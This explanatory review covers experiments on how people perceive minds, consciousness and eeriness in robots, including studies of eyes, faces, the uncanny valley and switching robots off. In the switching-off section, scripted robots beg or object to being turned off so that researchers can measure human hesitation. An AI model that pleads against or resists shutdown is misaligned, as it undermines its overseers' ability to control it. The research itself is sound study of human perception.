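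But a human appearance doesn't seem to be necessary. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Good to see you R2-D2*, showed 36 people a black circle that had an eye with a moving pupil, tentacles that could reach, or both. Participants pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a square. They were faster when the square's position, as seen from the circle's side, matched the key, but only if the circle had both an eye and tentacles, and the difference was tiny (493 milliseconds against 498). An eye alone had no detectable effect, which is a reason to doubt that eyes would make much difference on a robot without a human shape.

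Researchers also disagree about what these tasks measure. In a related task, people count dots on the walls of a room, and they are slower when a figure in the room faces a different number of dots than they see. In *I Don't See It Your Way*, the slowing was just as large when a barrier blocked the figure's view, so perhaps the figure only drew people's attention to one side. Similarly, people might answer "9" for a mannequin because it makes the far side of the table a convenient place from which to describe the number. Currie et al. (2024), in *More Than Meets The Eye*, suspect that beliefs about robots' minds may have seemed to matter so little partly because the robots were shown on a screen, with no shared task. Under any of these explanations, the mannequin result would still count against treating every social-looking response as evidence of perceived consciousness.

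### Eye contact with a human and a robot figure

The Tampere and Bremen team used still pictures, but eyes can also communicate by moving. Caruana, Hechler and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent*, using two animated figures, one human and one modelled on the humanoid robot iCub. All 137 people in the final sample played with both figures.

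On each turn, the figure sat at a table beside three blocks and moved its eyes three times. Participants knew that it needed one of the blocks to finish a model, and that it could reach the right block on some turns but needed their help on others. They had to decide whether it was asking for a block or just looking around, then give it one or give nothing. There were six patterns of eye movement, and 144 turns with each figure.

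| What the figure looked at, in order | Gave a block: human figure | Gave a block: robot figure |
|---|---|---|
| Three different blocks | 25.8% | 27.8% |
| The participant, then two different blocks | 41.3% | 41.9% |
| Two different blocks, then the participant | 56.0% | 57.4% |
| A block, the participant, a different block | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| The participant, a block, the participant | 89.8% | 89.0% |
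| A block, the participant, the same block | 95.8% | 96.0% |

The order of the eye movements made a very large difference, and the figure's appearance made almost none. Caruana and colleagues calculated that the results were about 16 times as probable if appearance had no overall effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor of about 16). Participants still noticed the difference between the figures, since they rated the human one as more human-like and more animated.

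People responded to the robot's eyes as they do to a person's, but this doesn't show that they thought either figure had a mind. The instructions had already described the figure as a partner who might need help, so it made sense to treat a look as a request, much as a driver treats a flashing indicator as a sign that a car will turn. Caruana and colleagues think participants probably took both figures to be artificial.

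Both figures also had human-shaped eyes. Caruana and colleagues note that differences between humans and robots had appeared in studies of robots with less human eyes, such as Nao, whose eyes don't move, and Baxter, whose eyes are drawings on a screen. One of these studies is *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* (Tidoni, Holle and colleagues, 2022). *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots* (Neuroscience News) reports that three- to five-year-olds could tell what a person intended from the person's eyes but couldn't do this with a humanoid robot. Eyes on a screen raised ratings of mind in the Tampere and Bremen experiment, so a robot's eyes may suggest a mind even if people can't read them as they read a person's. Linnunsalo says the team will next study how realistic the eyes need to be.

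### A missing signal or a broken face

The eyeless robots may have received lower ratings because people take eyes as a sign of a mind. Or people may think that a face with a blank patch where its eyes should be looks damaged or unfinished, and expect less of a damaged machine. The researchers removed the eyes from finished robots, so every eyeless picture lacked part of the robot's original design.

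The screen faces offer some evidence against the second explanation. A screen without eyes looks like an ordinary blank screen, not a damaged face, yet eyes still raised these robots' ratings. However, a blank screen can make a robot look switched off, which could itself lower the ratings.

A better test would add two kinds of control picture. One would show a robot designed without eyes, for example with a smooth visor that fits the rest of its head. The other would keep the eyes but replace another part of the face, such as the mouth, with a similar blank patch. The two explanations predict different results, illustrated here with invented ratings on the nine-point scale.

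| Picture | Rating if eyes signal a mind | Rating if damage is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Original face with eyes | 4 | 4 |
| Eyes removed | 3 | 3 |
| Visor, designed without eyes | 3 | 4 |
| Mouth removed, eyes kept | 4 | 3 |

The visor is the more informative control, because a mouth is also a social feature and people might see less of a mind without it even if the face looked intact. But people may imagine eyes behind a visor, as they would with a motorcycle helmet. To address this, the researchers could ask a separate group whether each robot looks able to see and whether it looks damaged, then choose visors that score low on both. They could also start with robots that the image generator had drawn without eyes and add eyes to a copy. If the version with eyes still got higher ratings, traces of editing couldn't be the cause, because that version would be the edited one.

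Even good controls might not separate the two explanations completely. Schein and Gray suggest in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* that people take strange eyes as a sign of a strange mind. If so, an eyeless face could be unsettling partly because of the mind people imagine behind it, and choosing control pictures that nobody finds unsettling would remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

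## A human face or visible wiring: when a human look causes unease

Robots that look very human may be unsettling partly because people imagine a mind behind the face, as they may with an eyeless face. Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed in *Feeling robots and human zombies* that such robots unnerve people because their appearance suggests they can feel, which people don't expect of a machine.

### One robot from two sides

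Gray and Wegner recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each person watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot from the University of Hertfordshire that has helped children with autism. One group saw Kaspar from the front, with its human-like face in view, and the other saw it from behind, where only its wiring and electrical components were visible.

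Participants then rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They used the same scale to rate Kaspar's experience (feeling pain and fear) and agency (planning actions and exercising self-control).

| Average rating, 1–5 | Face visible | Wiring visible |
|---|---|---|
| Unease | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Experience | 1.71 | 1.30 |
| Agency | 1.87 | 2.00 |

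The differences in unease and experience were medium-sized (*d* is about 0.65 and 0.52), and the difference in agency wasn't significant. But no average was above 2, so people who saw the face were typically only slightly uneasy and thought Kaspar had very little capacity to feel.

Gray and Wegner also tested whether the face made people uneasy by making Kaspar seem able to feel (mediation). They used a Sobel test, which multiplies the strengths of the two links, from face to perceived feeling and from perceived feeling to unease, and checks whether the product is further from zero than chance would usually produce. The result was significant (Z = 2.28, where the usual threshold is 1.96). People who rated Kaspar higher on experience also felt more uneasy, while ratings of agency didn't predict unease.

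Perceived experience seems to explain only part of the effect. By a rough conversion of the published figures, each extra point of perceived experience went with slightly under 0.4 points more unease. The face raised perceived experience by 0.41 points, so this accounts for about 0.16 of the 0.45-point difference in unease, or roughly a third. As in Koban and Banks's analysis, the order is uncertain, since some people may have felt uneasy first and then decided that Kaspar must have feelings.

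Using one robot rules out many confounds, such as size and purpose, but the two views differed in more than how human they looked. The front view showed Kaspar's eyes and had the robot facing the viewer, and adding eyes to a robot was enough to raise ratings of experience in the Tampere and Bremen study. The back view showed wiring, a reminder that Kaspar is a machine. The face may have raised perceived experience, the wiring may have lowered it, or both may have happened. A third video, filmed from behind with clothes covering the wiring, would have helped to separate these effects.

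### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but that liking drops for robots that look almost human and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. This drop is called the uncanny valley because it forms a dip in a graph of liking against human-likeness.

Two views of Kaspar can't reveal an uncanny valley, because finding a dip takes at least three points: one before it, one in it and one after it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, criticises Gray and Wegner for drawing conclusions about the valley from a single android. It also warns that eerie things aren't necessarily in the valley, since zombies and corpses are eerie for other reasons.

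*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, found that researchers had tested too few highly human-like robots to establish whether the dip in Mori's curve exists. The experiment with Kaspar is still evidence that a human-like face can cause unease, whether or not the unease follows that curve.

Gray and Wegner attribute the unease to people perceiving a mind where they don't expect one. The main alternative is that the robot's features conflict visually, as when realistic skin surrounds glassy eyes or a face has slightly wrong proportions. If that is correct, someone could find a robot creepy without wondering whether it feels anything. Grundke et al. (2024) list further possibilities, including difficulty categorizing the robot, avoidance of anything new, and a connection with how people see psychopaths.

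### A computer that feels hunger and fear

If apparent feelings cause unease, a machine that people believe can feel should be unsettling even without a face. Gray and Wegner tested this by giving 45 people a written description of a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One version described it as a normal but much more powerful computer, another as able to plan ahead and control itself, and a third as able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions.

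The feeling computer averaged 3.27 out of 5 for unease, compared with 1.36 for the planning computer and 1.22 for the normal one. The gap between the feeling and normal computers is more than four times the gap between the two views of Kaspar.

This is good evidence that people find the idea of a feeling machine unsettling, but weaker evidence about why Kaspar's face is unsettling, because people who saw the face hardly thought Kaspar could feel. The description told participants that the computer had emotions, and the idea of a computer that gets hungry is strange enough to make people uneasy on its own.

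In a third study, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read a description of him. Unease averaged 2.88 when the description said he couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear, 1.98 when it said he couldn't plan or make goals, and 1.88 when it said he was "quite normal". Gray and Wegner conclude that people are uneasy when something violates their expectations about feeling, whether it is a machine that has feelings or a person who lacks them.

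Later studies have only partly supported this. In four online experiments with written descriptions, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) also found that robots that could feel were the eeriest. However, they found that robots that could plan and control themselves were eerier than robots without a mind. Gray and Wegner found no significant difference between those two, but with only about 15 people per group, they could easily have missed one.

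In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Würzburg, Grundke failed to reproduce the effect with videos. The two experiments had 559 and 396 participants, some of whom saw a person harm the robot. The robot's supposed mental abilities didn't cause the aversion Grundke had predicted. Instead, people disliked robots that seemed incompetent. People who read about a robot can imagine one that fits the description, but those who see a clumsy machine may not believe it has feelings.

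In two other experiments in the dissertation, with 335 and 536 people, participants found robots that could read human minds eerie, more so than robots that could read emotions. Reading minds is a skill rather than a feeling, so mental capacities other than apparent feelings can also make people uneasy.

### Do strange faces need a mind to be creepy?

Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, asked 136 people to rate how eerie and cold ten types of stimuli were, and compared the ratings with the predictions of nine classes of theory. They found support for configural processing, the idea that people recognise things partly by how their features are arranged and notice small errors in the arrangement. If even an oddly arranged house can be eerie, perceiving feelings in a thing can't be the only cause of eeriness.

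Gray and Wegner agree that the unease has several causes. They mention research in which monkeys showed an uncanny valley, and they take this to suggest that perceiving a mind isn't always involved.

Children's reactions are harder to explain as an inborn response to faulty faces. In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman showed 240 children aged 3 to 18 the front or back of the robot Kaspar. Only those from about age nine found the front creepier, whereas an inborn aversion to almost-human faces should affect even the youngest. The link between creepiness and how much mind children saw in the robot also changed with age.

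Brink and colleagues think children come to find human-like robots creepy as they learn that machines shouldn't have minds like ours. This is plausible, but children also see more films about sinister dolls and robots as they get older. They could learn from these that almost-human faces are creepy without thinking about what machines can feel.

Another way to compare the explanations is to check whether the creepiest robots also seem to have the most mind. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, 624 people each rated a picture of either a human or one of four robots. The creepiest robot, a very human-like android, scored close to the human on mind, as Gray and Wegner's explanation predicts. But the second-creepiest robot scored about the same on mind as the two less creepy robots, so something else must have made it creepier.

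A robot's looks can also affect how people judge its moral decisions. In the same experiment, creepy robots got less approval than other agents for sacrificing one person to save several, but more approval for refusing to.

### Faces that seem less alive at a second look

Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, reverse part of Gray and Wegner's explanation. They suggest that people first see an android's face as belonging to someone with a mind, then withdraw that judgement when they notice that it isn't human, and that the unease is associated with this withdrawal.

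To test this, they showed 58 students 57 faces of humans, androids and mechanical-looking robots. The students rated how alive each face looked from 1 to 6 after seeing it for a tenth of a second, half a second and one second.

| Time on screen | Human | Android | Mechanical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 5.07 | 3.14 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.90 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| 1 second | 4.93 | 2.37 | 1.08 |

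Only the androids' ratings fell significantly. Wang and colleagues argue that if people first assumed an android was lifeless and later saw a mind in it, its ratings should have risen.

However, every student saw the faces in the same order, starting with the shortest time. By the time a face appeared for half a second, they had already seen it once. The ratings could have fallen because the students had a longer look or because they were seeing the face again.

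Wang and colleagues' second study suggests that having seen a face before affects how people rate it. Twenty-two students rated the faces in two rounds, one with ordinary greyscale pictures and one in which a filter removed the coarse detail after the first tenth of a second. Pictures shown for only a tenth of a second were therefore the same in both rounds, yet the androids' average rating for these pictures was 3.46 in the ordinary round and 2.69 in the filtered one. If the ordinary round came first, as the description of the procedure implies, students rated the androids lower when they saw them again, even with no extra time to look.

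This result still fits the idea that androids seem less alive once people recognise them as machines, although the change may come from remembering a face rather than examining it longer. The experiment also doesn't directly measure perceived consciousness, because looking alive is different from seeming able to feel.

### The same photograph of a human or a "robot"

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, studied how people would react to a robot that looked exactly like a person, with no visual flaws. They showed participants photographs of real people and told them that the people pictured were robots.

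In one experiment, 301 people saw a picture of a pharmacy employee. One group saw a woman described as human. Another saw the same woman described as an advanced humanoid robot. A third saw Erica, a real robot. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much the employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul, and how comfortable they would be shopping there.

| Picture and label | Consciousness and soul | Comfort |
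|---|---|---|
| Erica, "robot" | 0.90 | 3.92 |
| Woman, "robot" | 1.68 | 5.35 |
| Same woman, "human" | 8.60 | 9.11 |

Replacing Erica with a real woman raised the consciousness-and-soul score by 0.78 points (*d* = 0.41). Changing the woman's label from "robot" to "human" raised it by 6.92 points (*d* = 2.95). The pattern was the same without the five participants who didn't believe that the woman was a robot.

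The experiment doesn't show that looks matter little across all robots, because Erica is already one of the most human-like robots in ABOT. A box on wheels might have been a more informative comparison, though it could hardly have scored much below 0.90.

The score also averages ratings of consciousness with ratings of having a soul, and someone could think a robot might have the first but not the second. De Freitas and colleagues combined them because the answers were highly correlated (0.86). But if they calculated the correlation across all three groups, it would be high simply because most people rate humans high on both and robots low on both. It wouldn't show that people treat the two as the same when they think about robots.

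In a second experiment with a longer description, half of 201 people read that the woman in a picture was a future robot "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", which would look, move, converse and work like a person. The others read that she was human. Ratings for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning averaged 1.72 for the robot and 7.01 for the human. People also rated the robot much lower as a living, biological being (0.95 against 7.62), and those who saw the woman as less biological tended to give her lower ratings for consciousness and the other qualities.

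De Freitas and colleagues call this "anti-robot speciesism" and attribute it to a wish to favour our own species. But the description covers only the robot's appearance and behaviour, so people could accept all of it and still doubt that the robot was conscious. Someone might also think that consciousness requires a living body, a position in the philosophy of mind that needn't come from favouring humans.

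An experiment with 519 participants gives better evidence that people may play down a robot's mind when they would otherwise feel bad about how others use it. All of them watched a video of a supposedly perfect human-like robot. Those who then read that such robots work in radioactive mines until they die rated the robots' ability to understand harm and contemplate their own existence at 40 out of 100 on average. The average was 47 among those who read nothing about the robots' work and 49 among those who read that the robots eventually wear out. The effect is small, but the robot's looks and abilities were the same in every group.

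### Videos for and against robot minds

De Freitas and colleagues also tried to change people's beliefs directly. They assigned 200 people to watch a professor argue either that robots could have a conscious mind like ours or that they couldn't. Participants then wrote about why the arguments were probably true, which makes attitude change more likely. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds averaged 6.36 after the first video and 3.02 after the second. Everyone watched a video before rating this belief, so it is unclear which video had more influence.

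Participants next saw a picture of Erica. Those who had watched the video in favour of robot minds were more comfortable with her working in a shop (5.11 against 3.88) and more interested in having her as a companion (3.50 against 1.87). They also thought she blurred the line between humans and machines more (5.06 against 4.08).

Gray and Wegner's explanation seems to predict less comfort, not more. The two results may be compatible, because believing that robots could one day be conscious is different from reading that a computer is already hungry and afraid. A mind might also seem less out of place in Erica, who looks human, than in a supercomputer. But the video results show that belief in robot minds doesn't always make people more averse to robots.

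### Is there a ceiling?

Perceived consciousness doesn't seem to rise steadily with human-likeness. In Giebeler and colleagues' study, ratings of experience levelled off at medium human-likeness. *Seeing Minds in Others* found almost the reverse. People saw no more mind in humanoid robots than in mechanical ones, but saw more once the images included human features.

Part of this disagreement may come from what people thought they were looking at. ABOT contains only robots, whereas people may stop thinking of an image as a robot if it has human features. This could also explain why the android in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* had a mind score close to a human's. The questions called it "this agent", so some participants may have taken it for a person. By contrast, when De Freitas and colleagues called a real woman a robot, she scored very low for consciousness and a soul.

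Looking human probably makes something seem a little more conscious while people believe it is a machine, and much more conscious if it makes them think they are looking at a person. Knowing that it is a machine therefore limits how conscious it seems, but that limit can change if it depends on what people believe machines can be. The professor's videos changed beliefs about robots in general, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask whether Erica seemed more conscious afterwards.

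## Switched on or off: what an inactive robot seems to be

Someone who accepts that machines could be conscious might still think a robot without power isn't conscious. Whether a robot looks switched on or off could therefore affect how conscious people rate it, even if its body and face stay the same. In a photograph, viewers have to judge whether it is on from its lights, eyes and posture. In a video or in person, they can also see whether it moves.

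The most informative experiment would show people on-screen pictures of robots with several body plans, with each robot looking active in one picture and inactive in another. It would measure how conscious people think each robot is and whom they would save. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Researchers have studied parts of the question. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (2025) is about moral concern for robots of different forms. Nijssen et al. found that people were less willing to sacrifice human-like robots than mechanical ones, according to *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (2024). Studies of switching robots off mostly use one or two robots in a laboratory and tend to measure how alive a robot seems rather than how conscious it seems.

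### Capable of consciousness, or conscious now

Most people would say that someone in a deep, dreamless sleep is capable of feeling pain but isn't feeling any now. We can similarly ask whether an inactive robot could ever be conscious and whether it is conscious now.

A viewer who thinks a robot is conscious whenever it runs might see a switched-off robot as similar to a sleeping person, not conscious now but capable of it. Another viewer might take its dark eyes and slumped head as a reminder that it is only a machine, and decide that it could never be conscious. Someone who already thinks that robots can't be conscious would say that the robot isn't conscious and never could be, whether it is on or off. The wording of the question determines whether a researcher measures beliefs about the robot's current state or about its capacity for consciousness.

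| Question | Likely answer for a person in dreamless sleep | How switching a robot off could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it capable of being conscious? | Yes | Lower it, if being off makes the robot seem more like a mere machine |
| Is it conscious at this moment? | No | Lower it, among people who think the robot is conscious when on |
| How conscious is it? | Depends on how people read the question | Lower it for either reason |

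Many researchers ask about capacities, as Gray and colleagues did in their survey. Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026), in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, asked how far a talking gelatin figure was "capable of" the same 18 things, including consciousness. On such a scale, someone could give a robot the same score whether it was on or off, even if they were certain that nothing goes on inside it without power. The yes-or-no question that Koban and Banks analysed, whether a robot has "a mind", has the same limitation, since a person still has a mind while asleep.

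People's answers also depend on whether they are asked if something is "conscious" or "aware". Louis Longin of LMU Munich and his colleagues ran five experiments with 1,092 people in the UK, who read about a human or an AI that responded more or less strongly to things such as sounds and other people's emotions. Participants rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human, according to SciTechDaily's *AI May Seem Human-Like, but That Doesn’t Mean People Think It’s Conscious*. The gap was much smaller when they were asked about awareness of the surroundings.

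Exame's *IA pode agir como gente* (2026) attributes the result to people judging consciousness largely by what kind of thing is acting, and awareness more by what it does. If this is right, switching a robot off should lower ratings of awareness more than ratings of consciousness, because it changes what the robot does but not what kind of thing it is. The experiments didn't test this prediction, since they used written scenarios and didn't compare robots that were on with ones that were off.

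How something became inactive could also affect how much mind people attribute to it. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* describes research in which people attributed more mind to a patient in a persistent vegetative state if they read that a nurse had deliberately unplugged the patient's food supply. Reading about deliberate harm also led people to attribute more mind to a corpse and to a robot called George. A video of a person switching a robot off might therefore raise perceived mind by making the robot look like a victim, while the robot's inactivity lowered it. A picture that doesn't show how the robot became inactive would avoid this problem.

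### A switched-off robot that people didn't notice

*Mate or weight* (Law, Kasenberg and Scheutz) compared the same robot switched on and switched off, but with very few participants. They had two minutes to get keys out of a box. The box opened only while something held down a button, which was too far away for them to press while reaching into the box. They needed a weight, and the only object on the table heavy enough was Cozmo, a small robot. For a control group, the heavy object was a full pencil holder.

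The robot Cozmo was off in one condition, and in another it blinked, moved its head, introduced itself and announced when a minute had passed. Law and colleagues expected people to take longer to use Cozmo as a weight if they saw it as a social partner.

Thirteen people's results were usable: five with the inactive robot, four with the active one and four with the pencil holder. There was only weak evidence that whether Cozmo was switched on affected how soon people touched it (a Bayes factor of 2.8). The paper concludes that people tended to be slower with the active robot, although one sentence in its discussion has this the other way round. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because a talking robot could distract people from a puzzle and some participants may have thought that the experimenters didn't want them to touch the robot.

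In the questionnaire, three of the five people with the inactive Cozmo said they had seen no robot in the room, compared with one of the four with the active Cozmo. Several of these people had used the Cozmo to hold down the button. The numbers are tiny, but switching a robot off may stop people from recognising it as a robot. This seems less likely with a humanoid, whose shape is recognisable even when it is still. An experimenter who asks about "the robot" should therefore check what people think they are looking at. Law and colleagues suggest showing them a picture of the object and asking about that.

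### An arm that goes limp and an arm that folds up

A robot's last movement can affect how people interpret its shutdown. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, tested this with 40 undergraduates, who each sat at a table with an industrial robotic arm on it. The arm had seven joints and no human-like features.

The researcher said the arm was learning to sort screws. While the participant spent about two minutes sorting some, the arm nodded, leaned over the screws and turned from side to side as if watching. The researcher then asked the participant to switch the arm off to "prevent overheating". For 20 people, all the motors lost power at once, as usually happens when a robot shuts down, and the arm went limp. For the other 20, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors lost power.

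In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 20 participants who saw the arm go limp described the experience in negative terms such as "lifeless", "dead" and "dying", while 17 of the 20 in the other group used neutral terms such as "resting" and "going to sleep". Eighteen of those who saw the arm go limp wanted a different shutdown movement, and some suggested the slow fold without having seen it.

Participants also rated the arm on three scales from the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard measure in human-robot interaction that researchers normally score from 1 to 5. One of these, animacy, measures how alive something seems.

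| Average rating | Arm went limp | Arm folded up first | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 3.49 | 3.84 | 0.63 |
| Animacy | 2.68 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.05 | 3.61 | 0.81 |

These effects are medium to large, but a sample of 40 is too small to measure them precisely. The 95% confidence interval for animacy runs from about 0.1 to 1.4. Oberlender and Erel report p-values below 0.01 for animacy and intelligence, but a standard two-sided test on their published statistics gives about 0.02 for each. For likeability it gives about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

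None of the three scales measures perceived consciousness. A plant is alive without seeming conscious, and someone could find an arm lively without believing it feels anything. The words people used are also ambiguous. People say a phone has died or that they put a laptop to sleep, usually without meaning that either has a mind. Oberlender and Erel conclude that every participant described the movement in human terms, but one of their examples is "It gently returned to its place", which someone could easily say about a machine.

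Still, the difference between "dead" and "asleep" resembles the difference between something that can't be conscious again and something that merely isn't conscious now. The arm had no power in either group once it stopped, and the researcher had given no sign that anyone was destroying it. The way a robot stops may therefore influence whether people think of being off as permanent or temporary. To test this, researchers could ask participants whether the arm would be the same robot after someone switched it back on, and whether it could ever feel anything.

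The experiment can't show whether switching the arm off made it seem less alive, because everyone rated it after the shutdown. It compares two endings, and the arm that folded up also moved smoothly and with control for a few seconds longer. That extra movement could explain why people found it more alive and more intelligent.

### Reluctance to switch a robot off

How people act when switching off a robot may also reveal something about how they see it. In *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?*, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009) measured how long 62 people at a university in Kyoto hesitated before switching off a robot. Each person was in a room with one of two robots.

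Twenty-seven participants met iCat, a robotic cat 38 centimetres tall that can move its eyebrows, eyelids and lips. The other 35 met Robovie II, which is 114 centimetres tall and has a movable head and human-like arms. Participants spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the robot's help. Both robots followed the same script and got their suggestions from the same software.

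The researchers told participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When an alarm rang to end the game, the robot begged the participant to leave it on. Participants switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed its speech until it fell silent. The researchers measured the time from the alarm until the dial reached its final position.

The two robots didn't differ significantly in how long people hesitated (p = 0.48) or in how alive they seemed (p = 0.20), though people rated Robovie as more intelligent (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence that body plan makes no difference. With groups of this size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Both robots could talk and gesture, so a plain box might have produced a different result.

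The ratings again measure how alive the robot seemed, not how conscious. People placed it between six pairs of opposites, including "dead" and "alive", "mechanical" and "organic", and "apathetic" and "responsive". Hesitation may not even measure perceived life, because people who rated a robot as more alive didn't hesitate significantly longer. People may have hesitated because the begging surprised them, because erasing a memory seemed wasteful, or because they enjoyed hearing the voice slow down.

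Bartneck had used a similar procedure in 2007. WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013) describes participants sitting beside a talking cat robot and playing a game with it against a computer. They hesitated about three times as long before switching off an intelligent, agreeable robot as an unintelligent, disagreeable one. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that everyone eventually switched the robot off, with a scientist watching and making them comply.

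In a 2018 study with the small humanoid Nao, some participants heard the robot object to being switched off. Popular Science reports that 13 of them left it on, while another 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot did not object.

In another of Bartneck's experiments from 2007, people interacted with a robot that behaved in either a "smart" or a "stupid" way, and were then asked to destroy it with a hammer. According to Oberlender and Erel's summary, those who destroyed the smart robot felt negative emotions, including guilt and shame. They also mention a 2023 study by Wieringa and colleagues in which people felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an object that didn't respond to them.

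People took part in these experiments in person, so the reactions might be weaker if they only saw a robot on a screen. The 2007 and 2018 experiments varied what the robot said or did, so we can't use their results to judge the effect of appearance. In all the switching-off experiments, the robot was on when people made their decision. They may have hesitated because of what they thought an active robot would lose, but we can't infer from this how much of a mind they saw in the robot once it was off.

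### A gelatin robot that people ate

Nakata, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the eating experience of a pneumatically-driven edible robot*, made a small robot out of gelatin and sugar that moved when they pumped air into it. They had people eat it and compared a condition in which it moved with one in which it stayed still.

People saw the moving robot differently from the stationary one. According to Shimoyama and colleagues, movement could make people feel guilty about eating the robot, even though it was designed as food. The type of movement mattered too. The robot has two air chambers, and it seemed more emotional, alive and intelligent when air entered them in turn than when it entered both at once.

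This experiment also took place in person, and people could feel the robot move in their mouths, which no picture can reproduce. They might have felt guilty without deciding that gelatin was conscious. Keeping a gelatin robot still is also not quite like switching off a humanoid, because motionless gelatin looks like dessert rather than an inactive robot.

Shimoyama's team later gave the gelatin figure eyes, thin arms and a voice, and showed it to 1,094 Japanese adults in online videos. In one video it gave calm advice in a deep male voice. In another it made baby noises and reacted with joy, fear and anger to a waving hand and some toys. People rated the adviser higher for agency and the baby-like figure higher for experience, though both had the same body.

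People imagined feeling about equally guilty for eating either figure, and their guilt correlated only weakly with their ratings of the figure's agency (0.14) and experience (0.19). In the analysis, consciousness grouped with thought, planning and the other agency items rather than with fear and pain, so here too a high consciousness score may partly reflect how competent the figure seemed. Both figures moved, so this study can't show whether people would have seen less of a mind in a motionless one.

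### A two-by-two example

To learn how body plan and activation state together affect whether people think a robot is conscious, an experimenter would have to vary both. Suppose 400 people are split evenly into four groups, and each group sees a different picture: a humanoid that looks on, the same humanoid looking off, a box on wheels that looks on, or the same box looking off. Each person rates how conscious the robot is at that moment, from 0 to 100. The table shows three possible sets of results.

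| Average rating (invented numbers) | Humanoid, on | Humanoid, off | Box, on | Box, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two effects simply add up | 22 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Body plan matters only when robots are on | 26 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Body plan matters only when robots are off | 18 | 18 | 18 | 2 |

A main effect is the difference one factor makes, averaged over the other. In all three rows, the humanoid averages 18 across its two pictures and the box averages 10, so body plan has a main effect of eight points. The active robots also average 18 and the inactive ones 10, so activation state has a main effect of eight points too. Someone who looked only at the main effects couldn't tell the three rows apart.

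The three possibilities differ in the interaction between body plan and activation state, which is the number of points the humanoid loses when it is off minus the number the box loses. The interaction is 8 − 8 = 0 if the effects simply add up, 16 − 0 = 16 if body plan matters only when the robots are on, and 0 − 16 = −16 if it matters only when they are off.

With no interaction, a human shape adds eight points whether the robot is on or off, so people may be using the two cues independently. An interaction of 16 would suggest that a human shape makes people see more consciousness only in a robot that seems to be running. With an interaction of −16, the humanoid keeps its full rating when inactive, while the box loses almost all of its own. People might be treating the inactive humanoid as a sleeping person and the inactive box as a piece of equipment. Similarly, some of Law and colleagues'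 participants apparently didn't see the inactive Cozmo as a robot.

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. If ratings of each picture have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is two points for each main effect and four points for the interaction. An eight-point interaction would therefore be only two standard errors from zero, half as many as a main effect of the same size. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect would require four times as many people.

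Low ratings can also create an interaction that means very little. Suppose switching a robot off halves its rating, whatever its shape. If a humanoid falls from 16 to 8 and a box from 6 to 3, the interaction is 8 − 3 = 5 points, but only because the box started with a lower rating. Since people rate even humanoids very low for experience, researchers should report the four averages along with the interaction.

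In pictures, a humanoid can close its eyes and slump, while a box may have only one small light that goes out, so the humanoid would look more convincingly off. Closing its eyes could also lower its ratings because, as Tampere University reports, robots seem to have more of a mind when they have eyes. One solution is to keep the eyes and posture the same in the on and off pictures and use an identical status light on both robots. The experimenter could then ask a separate group whether each robot looks on, off or broken.

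### Adding a rescue choice

In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues measured both perceived consciousness and whom people would save, but with imaginary aliens instead of robots. In the first of three experiments, 50 people read about eight pairs of alien species. For each pair, they chose which group to rescue from a fire and rated each species' consciousness from 1 to 100. The researchers deliberately didn't define "conscious".

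The researchers adjusted the size of one group according to earlier answers. The first person in a chain of ten chose between saving ten aliens with a feature of interest, such as sharper vision, and ten aliens of a species without it. If that person saved the aliens with the feature, the next person chose between ten of them and 11 of the others. If the person saved the others, their number dropped to nine for the next person. A final number above ten for the species without the feature therefore means that people tended to value the species with the feature more.

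One species could distinguish very similar shades of red and learn that a treat would follow a light after a delay. People rated it about ten points more conscious than its counterpart, and by the end of the chains they were choosing between ten members of this species and an average of 14.4 members of the other. Having DNA and blood like ours had similar effects. Looking more human had no detectable effect on either measure, but the difference in appearance was modest. The more human-looking species had two hand-like limbs instead of five, and eyes side by side instead of one above the other.

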